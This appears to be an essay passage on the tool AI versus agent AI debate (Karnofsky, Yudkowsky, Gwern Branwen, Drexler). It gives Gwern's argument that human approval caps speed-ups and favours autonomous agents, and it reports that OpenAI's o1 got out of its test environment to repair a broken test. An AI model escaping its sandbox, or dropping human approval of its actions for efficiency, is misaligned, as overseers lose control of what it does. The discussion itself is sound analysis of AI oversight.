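Participants in a debate about AI safety also distinguished the ability to find good courses of action from the tendency to take them. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In the part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the institute assumed any AGI would be an agent pursuing goals, when it could be a tool instead.

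Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It considers many routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and shows the user the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to trick the user into taking a route she doesn't want. He described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action.

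If programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, they can build a very intelligent machine that only does the calculation. Karnofsky thought that they nearly always could, and that this kind of machine, a tool, should be the default picture of AGI. He expected a tool to be much safer than an agent because people could look at its reasoning before they did anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had already argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide which facts to look for and which lines of reasoning to pursue. Karnofsky found this argument vague and pointed out that ordinary software works without such goals. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* treated the proposed tool as an oracle that makes plans and doesn't modify itself.

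The writer Gwern Branwen gave a more developed reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One of his arguments is economic. People want to arrive, not to receive excellent directions, so they will pay more for a car that drives itself. A person who has to approve every step also slows the machine down. If approval takes up a given share of the total time, then:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of time that approval takes)

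Suppose a machine needs nine minutes to plan a trade and its owner needs one minute to approve it. Approval takes a tenth of the total time, so even a machine that planned instantly would make the process only ten times as fast. Once the machine needs just one minute, approval takes half the time, and making the machine faster can at most double the speed. The faster the machine plans, the larger the relative speedup from letting it trade without approval.

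Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A learner that can choose its own examples, run its own experiments and decide how long to think about each problem will learn faster than one that takes whatever it is given. He adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so it should do at least as well as the tool at everything, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

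Karnofsky had anticipated part of this worry, suggesting that a tool could report what data it needs and why, and a person could then collect the data or allow the tool to collect it in certain safe ways. That answers the worry in principle, but it brings back the delay, because a program that has to run ten thousand small experiments an hour can't wait for someone to approve each one.

The economic prediction has held up well. By 2026 the leading companies were selling agents that write and run code for hours, and If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says they do this because their customers want it. It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and that engineers can't keep their models docile just by wanting them to be. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, as evidence that language models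 already take initiative. Somebody had given o1 the task, though, so the initiative it showed was in how to complete it.

Branwen's argument about intelligence is good support for the claim that a very capable machine has to make many choices. But he uses "action" broadly, to include a neural network's choice of which part of a picture to examine closely. A machine could make all these choices while answering a single question, for a purpose it was given, and then stop. The argument does not require it to begin without a request or to form its own purposes.

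Karnofsky's agent doesn't need to do either of these things. It carries out the best action for a quantity somebody specified, and it might run only when somebody starts it. The nightly backup starts by itself but calculates almost nothing. In this debate, tools and agents differ in whether a person decides to carry out the machine's plan, which is separate from whether the machine waits to be asked.

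K. Eric Drexler extended the idea of ability without a single agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He questioned picturing a very intelligent system as one mind pursuing one set of aims, and proposed that general intelligence could come from a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job and some developing new services. A company using such a collection could get almost any intellectual work done, and no service would need goals beyond its current job.

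An AI built as a tool may become an agent if its owner follows its advice. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI asked for the best plan should consider all the resources its owner has, and that one of the most useful is the AI itself. The best plan may be to let the AI carry it out. The owner could refuse, but he would be turning down what he has reason to think is the best advice available.

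Even a tool that never acts can take over much of a person's initiative. Suppose the bookkeeper asks one every morning what he should do that he hasn't thought of. One day it suggests starting an evening orchestra for beginners, since the town has none and the school hall is empty on Tuesdays. He likes the idea, books the hall and puts up the posters. The tool only answered his question, but it produced the idea for the orchestra, which he might never have had himself.
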